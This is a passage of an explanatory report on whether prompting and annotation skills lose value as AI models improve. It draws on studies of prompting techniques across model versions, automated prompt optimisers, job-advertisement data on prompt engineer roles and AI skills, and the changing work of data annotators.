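If a skill's value depended only on what this index measures, a half-life of 12 months at the old pace would become about 6 months at twice the pace, or 8.6 months at 1.4 times. The 8.6-month figure may be the better guide for most workers because someone like an insurer's prompt engineer competes only with models the insurer can buy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the acceleration is much clearer once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.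 From public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the same rate.

### Why the two yardsticks don't combine

It's tempting to divide one number by the other. Ten years is 120 months, and 120 divided by 3.6 is about 33, so time horizons would double 33 times while an engineer's premium halved once. This doesn't mean that prompt engineers' skills become obsolete 33 times faster than engineers' skills. (Thirty-three doublings would also take models from tasks of one week to tasks of more than 160 million years, so the trend can't run that long in any meaningful sense.)

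A skill may not depend on the capability that METR measures. A clerk needs perhaps a minute to sort one of the insurer's letters. Models passed that length of task long ago, and the prompt engineer's value depends on how many letters the model still gets wrong from a plain instruction. We can't work out that number from the horizon growing from an hour to a week. The METR note adds that some tasks need a success rate of 98 per cent or more before automation is worthwhile, and that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work automated, because the remaining failures may take more human labour to fix.

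Better models also affect wages only after employers adopt them, rearrange the work and change what they pay. If the insurer reviews its models once a year, its prompt engineer could keep her wage premium for months after a release that makes her unnecessary. An annotator who works for an AI developer has less protection, because the developer has each new model first and can try it as a grader straight away.

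Models are still weak in the capabilities that matter most for some AI-specific skills. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training that rewards checkable answers is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Designing a good test is close to what the best red-teamers do, and scoring an argument is a kind of annotation. People who do either well could stay valuable through several doublings of the time horizon, even as those who mark answers that a program can check lose their value.

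## Do prompting techniques still improve what newer models produce?

A good prompt can give a language model information it lacks, such as what a particular insurer counts as a complaint. It can also help the model use abilities it already has, for instance by telling it to work through a problem in steps. Newer models need less of that help, but someone still has to supply the insurer's definition of a complaint. Newer models have also become good at writing prompts themselves.

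### Worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and personas

A prompt engineer can put a few worked examples before the new case. For the insurer, these might be "I have waited six weeks for my money", labeled as a complaint, and "Does my policy cover flooding?", labeled as a question. A raw model continues whatever text it gets, so after two labeled letters it will probably label the third. The examples also show where one category ends and the next begins, which can help any model.

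Step-by-step reasoning helps with problems that take several operations. Suppose a policy costs £40 a month, with 10 per cent off after six months, and a customer asks what the first year costs. Early models often got such sums wrong when they answered immediately. A model computes each new word from all the text so far, so if it first writes that six months at £40 cost £240 and six at £36 cost £216, it can use both figures to reach £456.

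The technique is usually called chain of thought (CoT). According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), users at first had to write new sample solutions for each kind of task. Kojima and colleagues then found in 2022 that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" improved results on many benchmarks, though often by less than a prompt written for the task. In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2025), Sprague, Yin and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers, tested 14 models, and found that the technique helps mainly with mathematics and logic.

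A persona is a role given to the model, as in "You are an experienced claims handler", on the theory that text introduced as an expert's work should continue in an expert's manner. The evidence for this is thin. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Khojah and colleagues told models to act as a software developer who follows best practices. The code had fewer signs of poor design but was no more likely to work.

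### How training took over step-by-step reasoning

In *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) observed this change by giving true-or-false logic puzzles to three leading models in December 2023 and three more in August 2024. Given a plain question, the older GPT-4 usually wrote just "True" or "False", while GPT-4o wrote about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), reasoning in steps without being asked.

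| Model | Tested | Plain question | Asked for steps | Taught a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 47% | 65% | 69% |
| Gemini Pro | 2023 | 48% | 62% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 83% | 75% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 93% | 93% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 83% | 84% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 73% | 86% | 98% |

Asking for steps added 18 percentage points to GPT-3.5 Turbo's score and nothing to GPT-4o's. A prompt that taught the model to start from the given facts and apply the rules until it reached the answer (last column) still added 14 points for Claude 3 Opus, so the generic request lost its value sooner than the specific method did. The stall in the paper's title did not last, as developers soon began to train models specifically to reason.

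OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples of these reasoning models. *Semantic Deception* (2025) explains that their developers used reinforcement learning, among other methods, to make them produce a chain of reasoning before every answer. Users of some later models can choose the amount of reasoning from a menu. In the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), GPT-5 scored 70 per cent for following instructions at its lowest reasoning setting and 89 per cent at its highest. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with reasoning on, so choosing the setting still takes some judgement, though much less than writing sample solutions did.

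### Do the gains shrink from one model to the next?

Rudyk and colleagues set out to measure how prompting techniques age. They asked models to write 218 Python functions taken from real software projects, and ran tests to see whether the code worked. The team compared five prompts:

- a plain request
- the request with two worked examples
- the request with an instruction to think carefully and explain the answer step by step
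- the same instruction with contrastive examples, meaning two correct explanations and two wrong ones
- the same instruction with a further one to express all the reasoning in code.

They ran every prompt three times on an older and a newer model from each of three families, which gave 218 × 5 × 6 × 3 = 19,620 answers. They then dropped 23 functions for which a model failed to produce usable code. The table shows how many of the remaining 195 functions worked with a plain request, averaged over the three runs, and how each technique changed that number.

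| Model | Plain request | Worked examples | Step by step | Contrastive examples | Reasoning in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | +8.3 | −1.0 | +6.7 | −6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | +2.3 | −1.7 | +7.7 | −2.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | −4.0 | −2.3 | −3.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | +1.7 | −1.0 | +4.7 | −1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | +7.3 | +6.7 | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 79.3 | +9.3 | −3.0 | +9.7 | −3.3 |

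The benefit of worked examples fell by 72 per cent between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, while that of contrastive examples rose slightly, so we can't calculate a single half-life for prompting from these results, even within one family of models. Rudyk and colleagues conclude that newer GPT models have absorbed much of what structured prompts used to provide, whereas Qwen models continue to benefit. But the older Qwen model did worse with examples of either kind than without them, so the newer model's gains from examples are new. Perhaps a long prompt confuses a weak model, even if a slightly better model can use it.

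The Mistral comparison mixes size with age, because Mistral Large has about 123 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and Mistral 7B has 7 billion. A bigger problem is that GPT-4o's success rate on the same 195 functions was on average 6.5 percentage points higher in Khojah and colleagues' earlier experiment, while no technique in the table added more than 5 points. Worked examples also added 3.9 points to GPT-4o's score in that experiment, nearly as much as the 4.3 points they added to GPT-3.5 Turbo's in the later one. Differences in how the two teams ran their tests could therefore explain part of why worked examples appear to help newer models less.

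The newest models in the experiment date from 2024 because the team wanted models trained before the test functions appeared as a dataset, to reduce the risk that they had memorised the answers. Rudyk and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues that compared GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1-mini on software tasks. It found that the reasoning model often did as well or better with a plain request. Most leading models now reason before answering, so the table may overstate how much these techniques still help.

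The techniques may matter more to companies that use small models to save money. In *PRIME* (2026), a structured prompt raised average accuracy on algorithmic problems from 37 to 90 per cent, and the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, had the largest relative gain, from 24 to 84 per cent. But in *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026), better prompts added 28.8 points to one small model's score for sorting queries and nothing to another's.

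### Can a careful prompt do harm?

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, argues that elaborate prompts can make a strong model perform worse. Khan wrote strict rules for solving school mathematics problems, including a ban on outside common sense. One problem asks for the cost of party bags at 0.75 bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests don't turn up. GPT-4o allowed for the missing guests twice when given a simple step-by-step prompt, but answered correctly when given the rules.

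GPT-4o solved 97 of 100 problems with the rules and 93 with the simple prompt. Khan ran each problem only once, so this four-problem gain could easily be luck. GPT-5 did worse with the rules, scoring 94.0 per cent on 1,317 problems, against 96.4 per cent with the simple prompt. That difference of about 31 problems is firmer evidence, though it also comes from single runs. Khan labels GPT-5 as a preview from October 2024, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, so it isn't clear which model produced these results.

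Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) show in *Prompting Science Report 1* how misleading single runs can be. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 PhD-level science questions, repeating each question 100 times with each prompt. Some prompts began with "Please answer the following question" and others with "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's success rate on individual questions differed by as much as 63 percentage points between the two wordings, but the differences cancelled out over the whole set.

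Telling the model how to format its answer made a more reliable difference. GPT-4o answered about 30 per cent of the questions correctly on all 100 attempts with that instruction, compared with about 22 per cent without it. The share it got right on most attempts barely changed, so the instruction mainly made the model more consistent. This would help an insurer that wants identical letters filed identically, but asking for a particular format requires little expertise.

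### Letting a program write the prompt

The prompt engineer's cycle of writing, testing and revising can run automatically. In an early method called APE, described in the 2023 paper *Large language models are human-level prompt engineers*, a model proposes instructions and a program keeps those that score best. A later method, OPRO, shows the model its earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, added a diagnosis of what went wrong. (This is a different Agrawal from the economist.) For the insurer, GEPA would work like this:

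1. Staff sort some letters. The program divides them into a practice set and a selection set, and scores a simple starting prompt on the selection set.
2. The program picks a prompt from its pool and runs it on a few practice letters.
3. A model receives the prompt, the answers, the reasoning behind them, the scores and any written feedback. It rewrites the prompt to fix the failures.
4. The program runs the new prompt on the same practice letters. If the score improves, it adds the prompt to the pool and scores it on the selection set.
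5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, then returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

GEPA picks the prompt to revise from those that do best on at least one selection example, favouring those that lead on more examples. If it always revised the top prompt, it could get stuck making small changes to one idea. A prompt that files fewer letters correctly overall can still be picked because it handles the disputed ones. In a test with Qwen3 8B on four tasks, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always choosing the top prompt.

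The resulting prompts contain detailed advice about the task. One system searches for documents twice before answering, and its original prompt for the second search was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query". GEPA's version adds detailed guidance, such as to search for the wider region if the question is about that region but the first search found the population of a small parish. Prompts like this raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score across six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2.

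In some comparisons, automated prompt optimizers outperform human prompt writers. *GFlowPO* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on six reasoning tasks where the model had room to improve. The model scored 71.2 with a plain request, 71.5 with worked examples and 71.2 with a hand-written prompt. GEPA, an automated optimizer, raised the score to 76.8, and the paper's own method raised it to 77.5. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA started from hand-written prompts and improved two accuracy measures by 1.5 and 2.8 points, and made the prompts about four and a half times as long.

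Programs that optimize prompts don't always beat prompts written by people. In a pilot reported in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026), neither GEPA nor a rival called SkillOpt improved on a hand-tuned prompt. The main experiment used two recent reasoning models and started both programs from a one-line request. GEPA raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score on mathematics problems from 85.2 to 90.8 per cent and Qwen3.8-27B's from 82.8 to 90.4. Much of DeepSeek's gain came from putting answers in a complete and readable form. Neither program improved either model's performance on questions that require combining facts from several documents.

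Testing many prompts on the same examples can also produce gains that aren't real. If a program scores k equally good prompts on n examples and keeps the best, luck alone will make the winner look better than the starting prompt by roughly

(σ/√n) × √(2 ln k),

where σ is the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference between two prompts' scores. With 20 prompts, 50 examples and a σ of 0.24, this comes to 8.3 percentage points. In a run with these values, SkillOpt seemed to gain 6 points, but on new problems the gain was only 0.4. A prompt engineer who keeps some letters back for a final test would catch this.

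A prompt tuned for one model can improve or worsen another model's results. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts optimised for Qwen3 8B added 9.0 points to GPT-4.1 Mini's average score, about three-quarters of the gain from prompts optimised for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. But in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a grammar-correction prompt tuned for Gemini cut Qwen3-8B's score from 50.7 to 23.6. A company can run the optimiser again for each new model. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports a total cost of about $800 for 141 optimisation runs on eight models, or less than $6 a run.

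GEPA's successors include *AdaGEPA* (2026) and *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026), which aim to make better use of each test. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents* (Xue and Yang, 2026) removed most of the fixed procedure. It gave GPT-5.5 a goal, some data, a budget and a way to score results, and let the model decide how to improve a reusable set of instructions. This approach beat GEPA in five of six comparisons. Weaker models still needed the fixed procedure, and the smallest couldn't produce any valid actions without it.

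The same experiment is good evidence that strong models still benefit from better instructions. GPT-5.5 gained 9 to 36 points on four benchmarks from instructions it had developed. On three of the four, it gained more than the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B did from instructions GPT-5.5 had written for it. But on a mathematics benchmark, GPT-5.5's score fell from 38.7 to 34.7 per cent when it rewrote its instructions once without testing, and rose to 68.6 per cent with testing.

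### When users improve along with the model

The best evidence that human prompting complements better models comes from an online experiment with image models. In 2023, Jahani, Manning and colleagues asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture by writing at least ten prompts (*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, 2026). They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 secretly rewriting the prompts. A program measured how closely each image resembled the target.

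People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on the similarity scale. To find out why, the team ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. They scored 0.0084 higher than they had on DALL-E 2, so the better model accounted for about 51 per cent of the gain. The prompts that DALL-E 3 users had written scored another 0.0079 higher, so people adapting to the model accounted for 48 per cent. Those prompts gave no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, so their value depended on the newer model.

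In economic theory, a better AI model can make prompting effort either more or less worthwhile. In the team's simple economic model, output quality is 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the AI model's capacity, s is the user's skill and x is her effort. Each unit of effort reduces her payoff by k, so her best level of effort is ln(θs/k)/(θs). This rises with θ only while θs is less than about 2.7k. If k is small, as the team assumes, users should therefore put in less effort when the AI model improves. Instead, people using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24 per cent longer than those using DALL-E 2, perhaps because DALL-E 3 could use details that DALL-E 2 ignored.

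Adapting prompts mattered much less in a second experiment in 2025, in which 1,857 people designed logos from short briefs. The better model accounted for about 93 per cent of the improvement and adapted prompts for 7 per cent, which was too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-4.1 nano judged the logos, and human raters disagreed with each other too much to provide a firm check on its judgements.

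GPT-4's rewriting of prompts cut the benefit of DALL-E 3 by 58 per cent in the copying task and made no clear difference to the logos. This does not contradict the results for automatic optimisers, because automatic prompt writing works well when the program has a way to measure success. GEPA tests each change against examples with known answers, whereas GPT-4 embellished prompts without access to the picture that the user wanted to copy.

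These results are evidence that prompting is useful, but not that it should earn a large wage premium. The participants were ordinary online panelists who adapted by trial and error in about 25 minutes, without training. The experiments also tested only one change of image model, and Jahani and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ for text and programming.

### What context engineering keeps and drops

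*Context Engineering* (2026) argues that competent prompting remains a baseline skill for anyone who works with language models, and that prompt engineering suits a person who asks a model a question and reads the reply. An agent that handles a customer's claim from start to finish also needs context engineering. Someone has to decide, for example, whether the agent gets the customer's earlier letters and what it remembers between steps.

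Context engineering still requires much of the old skill. The context engineer has to define a complaint, choose examples of difficult cases, specify the form of the answer and test everything on letters that staff have sorted. She can drop most all-purpose phrases, such as "think step by step", along with politeness and probably personas. In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, the additions that most clearly made code more likely to work gave the model facts about the task. These were examples and the function's signature, which states the inputs the function should accept.

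Better reasoning can't fully replace such facts. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for a new type of AMD chip. The programs used 4.3 per cent of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average, and 16.3 per cent when the system also supplied passages from technical manuals. Average use rose to 30.5 per cent when GEPA looked up relevant passages after a program failed and added the lessons to GPT-4o's prompts.

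That last result also suggests that context engineering could be automated, since GEPA was choosing which passages to use. In Xue and Yang's experiment, GPT-5.5 decided what evidence to gather and when to stop, while people set the goal, the limits on data and spending, and the scoring.

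## What happened to the job of prompt engineer and to demand for AI skills?

Good instructions still improve a model's work, but programs can now write many of them, and ordinary users can learn to write passable ones by trial and error. Neither helps people who hope to write prompts for a living. Employers once offered high pay for this work, and their job advertisements are the main record of what happened to the job and the skill.

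### The rise and fall of the title

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic offered up to $335,000 a year for a "prompt engineer and librarian" in San Francisco. According to TIME for Kids' *This AI Job Is Hot*, applicants needed "a creative hacker spirit" and a love of solving puzzles. Boston Children's Hospital also advertised for a prompt engineer, and about 2,000 people had taken one expert's online courses. That November, Lanxon and Davalos wrote for Bloomberg that prompt engineering had shown "some staying power".

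By the spring of 2025, the press was calling the job of prompt engineer obsolete. Fore (2025), in *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing*, blamed rapid advances in AI. The evidence came mostly from the job site Indeed and a Microsoft survey.

In January 2023, 2 in every million searches by American job seekers on Indeed were for prompt engineering roles. The number rose to 144 in April 2023 and later settled at 20 to 30, according to People Matters and Salesforce Ben, which cite the Wall Street Journal. The share of searches therefore fell by about four-fifths from its peak but remained at least ten times higher than in January 2023. Better models probably don't explain the timing, because interest peaked only about five months after ChatGPT's release. Job seekers may have read about the $335,000 salary, searched for similar jobs and found very few.

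Microsoft asked 31,000 workers in 31 countries which new roles their companies were considering adding in the next 12 to 18 months. Prompt engineer ranked second from bottom, according to Korn Ferry's *The Hottest Job of the Year Goes Cold*. Jared Spataro, a marketing chief at Microsoft, is quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Just Took Over the Hottest Job…in AI* as giving one reason, which is that newer models ask follow-up questions, so users no longer need the perfect prompt. TechRepublic's *Forget Prompt Engineering* also mentions cautious hiring in 2025, but that should have held back the other new roles too.

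The survey is better evidence about demand for the job title than about demand for the skill, because a company that expected its existing staff to write prompts had no reason to plan a new role for it. Korn Ferry reports that language model developers still employed prompt engineers, while many other firms were moving theirs into different AI jobs.

### Was there ever a profession to lose?

Vu and Oppenlaender (*Prompt Engineer*, 2025) collected LinkedIn job ads from 60 countries on 7 April 2025, searching for the exact titles of prompt engineer and four established data and AI jobs. After removing near-duplicates, they had 8,272 ads for data engineers, 6,782 for data analysts, 5,524 for data scientists, 1,958 for machine learning engineers and 72 for prompt engineers. They give the total as 20,662, although these counts add up to 22,608. Prompt engineers made up about 0.3 per cent of either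 total.

Vu and Oppenlaender argue that this was probably near the peak. Agents came into everyday use only in late 2025, so in April people still wrote most prompts by hand, and employers had as much reason to hire a specialist as they ever would.

This is a reasonable guess about what came afterwards, but a count from a single day can't show the earlier trend. Prompting skill probably improved results more with the weaker models of 2023, but far fewer companies used models then. The search figures suggest that job seekers' interest peaked earlier, but they don't measure employers' demand.

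Even if April 2025 was the peak, 72 vacancies in 60 countries hardly amount to a profession. Entrepreneur mentions a larger figure of about 3,000 jobs on Indeed at around the same time, but this presumably includes jobs where prompting was only part of the work. Indeed's staff also described the title as rare. TechSpot reports that, according to Indeed economist Allison Shrivastava, employers had usually made the work part of roles such as machine learning engineer or automation architect.

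The LinkedIn ads fit that description. Vu and Oppenlaender used a language model to extract the skills listed in each ad. "Prompt engineering" appeared 47 times in ads for prompt engineers and 285 times in ads for the four established jobs, so about six in seven mentions were in ads for established jobs. Even so, only slightly more than 1% of the ads for those jobs listed it.

The few dedicated prompt engineering jobs also required more than skill with words. Fore recalls that the press had promised pay of up to $200,000 with no coding required, but Python, a programming language, appeared at least 33 times in the 72 ads. Many ads also called for knowledge of language models, communication skills and problem-solving skills. Vu and Oppenlaender conclude that prompt engineering is a distinct skill, useful in many professions, rather than a profession of its own.

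A dedicated prompt engineer makes most sense in an organization whose work is finding out what models can do. In July 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, advertised for a senior prompt engineer at £65,000 to £135,000. The job was to draw out the abilities of advanced models for the institute's evaluations and to improve the software that lets them act as agents. An insurer that only uses a model to sort letters has much less reason to hire one.

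We can't calculate a half-life for the job of prompt engineer because we don't have comparable counts of the title from at least two dates. Only job seekers' searches clearly fell, and many of those people were looking for a job that hardly existed.

### Basic AI skills down, hands-on AI skills up

Demand for the skill within other jobs is easier to follow, although the figures seem to conflict. Workday (2026), which sells staff-management software, published a report on the global workforce in October. Past the Bots' *From 'AI Literacy' to Hands-On AI Skills* (2026) summarises its findings on job ads. Basic AI skills here means things like simple prompting or being able to use ChatGPT, while hands-on skills include building tools, automating workflows and AI engineering.

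*Show your work(flow)*, in Dynamic Business, gives September 2026 figures from SEEK, an Australian job site. CIO Dive reports on LinkedIn's data, and IT Brief Australia reports on Indeed's.

| Data | Mentioned in job ads | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday, from Past the Bots | Basic AI skills | From a peak in January 2026 | −25% |
| Workday, from Past the Bots | Hands-on AI skills | September 2025 to July 2026 | +51% |
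| LinkedIn, from CIO Dive | AI literacy | One year | More than +70% |
| SEEK, from Dynamic Business | Prompt engineering | Apparently one quarter | +150% |
| SEEK, from Dynamic Business | Any AI skill | Year to September 2026 | +70% |
| Indeed in Australia, from IT Brief Australia | AI in any context | Year to February 2026 | +88% |

The period covered by SEEK's prompt engineering figure is uncertain. Dynamic Business doesn't state it, but gives the figure right after quarterly figures for mentions of Claude and Gemini.

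Workday's fall and LinkedIn's rise could both be right, because Workday measures from a peak and LinkedIn measures over a year. For example, if 100 in every 10,000 job ads asked for basic AI skills in July 2025, 200 in January 2026 and 150 in July 2026, demand would be down 25 per cent from its peak but up 50 per cent over the year.

SEEK's 150 per cent rise started from a very low base. AI skills of any kind appeared in 2.4 per cent of Australian ads that September. In New Zealand, SEEK found terms related to generative AI in only about 4 per cent of AI-related ads. If the proportion is similar in Australia, about 1 ad in 1,000 there mentions generative AI, and fewer mention prompt engineering. A rise from 2 ads in 10,000 to 5 would produce SEEK's figure. Similarly, mentions of generative AI in ads on Indeed had grown by 170 per cent a year earlier and still reached only 3 ads in every 1,000.

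Workday and SEEK may also be counting different skills. If a marketing agency deleted "familiar with ChatGPT" from its job ads for account managers and added "prompt engineering" to its job ad for the person who builds its AI agents, Workday's count of basic skills would fall and SEEK's count of prompt engineering would rise. Such a change would fit the move towards context engineering.

Demand has also spread well beyond technology. In Singapore, about 60 per cent of the 2025 ads that mentioned AI were for roles outside technology, according to AsiaOne's *About 60% of AI-linked job postings in 2025 were for non-tech roles* (2026), which reports a government agency's study of over 300,000 ads a year. India's Naukri, another job site, found AI skills in 15.4 per cent of technology job descriptions in 2026 and in 1.59 per cent of other job descriptions. Both findings can be true because most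 jobs are outside technology, so a small share of them can still be a large number.

### Does a 25 per cent fall give a half-life?

If the fall in basic AI skills took the six months from January to July 2026 and continued at the same rate, the half-life would be

6 × ln 2 / ln(1/0.75) ≈ 14.5 months.

Over the ten months that Workday measured, demand for hands-on skills grew fast enough to double in about 17 months.

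The 14-month half-life is uncertain. If the fall had taken only three months, the half-life would be about seven months. January may also have been an unusual month. In an earlier analysis of job ads in four industries, Workday warned employers about AI-literacy hiring that spikes when budgets are renewed and disappears in later quarters. If that happened in January 2026, part of the fall is seasonal and could reverse the following January. Comparing one January with the next would avoid this seasonal effect.

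More importantly, this is a half-life of mentions, so it can't be compared with the ten years or more that engineers' and programmers' pay premiums took to halve. As with Flash, demand for a skill can vanish without hurting the wages of the people who had it. Mentions can also fall because a skill has become universal. Hale (2026), in *'That is the wrong model for the AI era'*, reports that employers now expect basic AI skills from all workers, and an employer who expects a skill from everyone may stop listing it. Past the Bots compares putting ChatGPT on a résumé with putting Microsoft Office on one in 2012, when Office skills were still useful but no longer distinguished applicants.

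### Do AI skills still earn extra pay?

The 2026 evidence on pay is thinner than the evidence on job ads. Hale reports that most employers say they would pay a premium for AI skills, but what they actually pay may differ. The strongest evidence is Naukri's study of nearly 27,000 professionals and over 300,000 job descriptions, described in The Pioneer's *AI skill demand rises over 17-fold in technology jobs, says report* (2026). Workers with AI skills had higher median salaries than workers without them, in IT and in other jobs. Pay for jobs that use AI had also grown faster over the previous four years.

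Some of this difference probably comes from experience. In the same study, hiring for AI skills grew fastest among people with 13 to 16 years of experience, followed by those with more than 16. People with that much experience would earn above the median even without AI skills.

A similar problem affects any pay comparison that mixes occupations. Suppose developers earn £60,000 and clerks £30,000, whether or not they have AI skills. If seven in ten workers with AI skills are developers, compared with one in ten of those without, average pay is £51,000 in the first group and £33,000 in the second. The 55 per cent gap looks like a premium for AI skills, but it comes entirely from the difference in occupations.

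*LinkedIn Data Shows AI Skills Demand Surged 142% in 12 Months*, a page by the software vendor Rework, has a May 2026 headline that puts the AI wage premium at 56 per cent, double its level a year before. There is reason to be careful with that figure, because the doubling could mean that employers value the skill more, or just that more of the people who list it are senior developers. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to compare people in the same job with similar experience, or follow the same people before and after they learned the skill.

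None of these figures isolates prompting. "AI skills" covers everything from asking ChatGPT for a summary to training a model, and the premium for training models could grow while the premium for writing prompts disappears. The advertised salaries for prompt engineers don't help much either, because Anthropic's $335,000 was the top of a range for a job in an expensive city, and the British institute's range was for a senior government post.

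The number of people who can prompt is growing, which should lower any pay premium for the skill. Coursera, which sells online courses, ranks prompt engineering fourth among its learners' fastest-growing data skills in 2026. HCAMag's *Despite worker upskilling, few employers hiring for AI skills* describes a report by Udemy and Indeed, which found that manufacturing employees devote about 60 per cent of their learning to AI while employers in the sector still hire mainly for traditional needs such as quality control. *The Skills Mismatch Economy* (2026), by Wharton and Accenture, introduces an index that tracks which skills are oversupplied and which affect wages. An index like this, repeated over several years, could show whether pay for prompting falls as more people learn it.

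### How job ads can mislead

SEEK's ads for AI engineers rose by 295 per cent between one September-to-February period and the next, the Geraldton Guardian reports. Some of these engineers probably do the work of a 2023 prompt engineer under a new title. Vu and Oppenlaender left "AI engineer" out of their comparison because employers use the title for several different jobs and it has come to overlap with prompt engineering. Their count of 72 therefore shows how rare the title "prompt engineer" was, and the number of people doing such work could be much higher.

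Employers also leave out skills that seem obvious. The skills listed in 72 ads for prompt engineers included only 47 mentions of "prompt engineering", so at least 25 of the ads, about a third, didn't list it under that name. Employers could certainly also leave the phrase out of an ad for a marketing manager, even if the job involves writing prompts all day.

The number of AI job ads depends heavily on which ads are counted. In February 2026 Indeed found that 6.2 per cent of Australian job ads mentioned AI, but in a March report SEEK put the share at less than 2 per cent. SEEK looks for AI-related knowledge and skills, while a mention on Indeed can also mean that the employer uses AI to recruit, as ChannelLife Australia points out. Some matches are errors. *Forty-Four Percent Of Job Postings Said Workday And The Word Was Ours* (Lane, 2026) traces the inflated count of one word to the analyst's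 side rather than to the employers.

Nearly two-thirds of Indeed's AI-related ads in Australia came from 1 per cent of employers, so a handful of companies rewriting their standard ads could look like a change in the whole labour market. Duplicates add to this problem, because an international company may post nearly the same ad in several regions. Vu and Oppenlaender discarded at least a third of their 34,010 records for this reason. MBIE, the ministry that publishes New Zealand's official index of online job ads, says it also removes duplicates within and between websites.

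Changes in how ads are counted can also distort trends. SEEK adds new AI terms to its list as they emerge, which makes growth look faster unless it also searches older ads for them. *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce* (Popa, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found a sharp rise in mentions of prompt engineering after 2021 in a sample of 157,552 ads. But the sample combined thirteen sources, including a general American sample from 2019 and several collections containing only AI jobs, so part of the rise could come from more AI jobs in the later years.

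Job ads could also overstate demand for a fashionable skill and miss much of the demand for an ordinary one. A company may never fill the post it advertises, or may leave the ad up after filling it. If it gives the work to someone it already employs, as Korn Ferry says many firms did with prompt engineering, it may not advertise at all.

Finally, most of these figures come from companies with something to sell. Workday sells personnel software; SEEK, Indeed and LinkedIn sell job advertising; Coursera and Udemy sell courses; and Past the Bots sells help with résumés. Several of them benefit from news that last year's skills are out of date. The figures may still be accurate, and these companies hold data that few others have, but the 25 per cent fall in basic AI skills needs confirmation from a source with no commercial interest in the result.

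## What has become of the people who label and grade data for AI?

Very few companies employed prompt engineers under that title, but annotation employs many people. About 30,000 professionals a week work through Mercor, which supplies AI developers with human data, and its rival Scale AI claims a pool of more than 700,000 people with degrees. Both figures come from *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (Dzieza, 2026), a report for The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 workers. Models can now do much of what annotators did in 2022, yet some firms that sell human data are growing fast. The work has shifted from tasks anyone can learn in an hour to tasks that require professional expertise.

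### From labels to simulated workplaces

The simplest annotation job is sorting items into categories, such as marking each letter to an insurer as a complaint, a claim or a question. An annotator can learn it from one page of instructions. A label of this kind cost about 9 cents on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, based on prices in Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli's *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (2023). Language models can now do most such labelling of text, but people still do some of it for sound and video. Dzieza met a former online tutor whose employer had replaced him with a chatbot. He was now playing recordings at a tenth of normal speed and marking to the millisecond when each speaker started and stopped.

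Judging answers takes more thought. The annotator checks a reply to an angry customer for errors, or picks the better of two drafts. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on comparisons like that. The remaining human raters work under time pressure. One rater of Google's AI products had her time per task cut from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, according to a Guardian report cited in Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026). In a survey by the Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity, 160 American data workers reported median pay of $15 an hour (AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*).

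An expert annotator writes the ideal reply to the customer herself, known in the trade as a "golden output". The developer may also want a reasoning trace, in which she explains each step towards her answer in the style of a chatbot's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model can use similar steps later. A copywriter whom Dzieza calls Katya came to Mercor through an advertisement for work starting at $45 an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) puts the top rates for specialists at $150 an hour or more.

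She may also have to write the rubric. For a reply to the angry customer, it might require the right policy clause, the deadline for an appeal and no promise of a payment that the insurer hasn't agreed to. A model can then use the rubric to grade any number of replies. On Katya's first project, hundreds of people wrote questions that a user might ask, then ideal answers, then detailed lists of what made those answers ideal. Each task took several hours.

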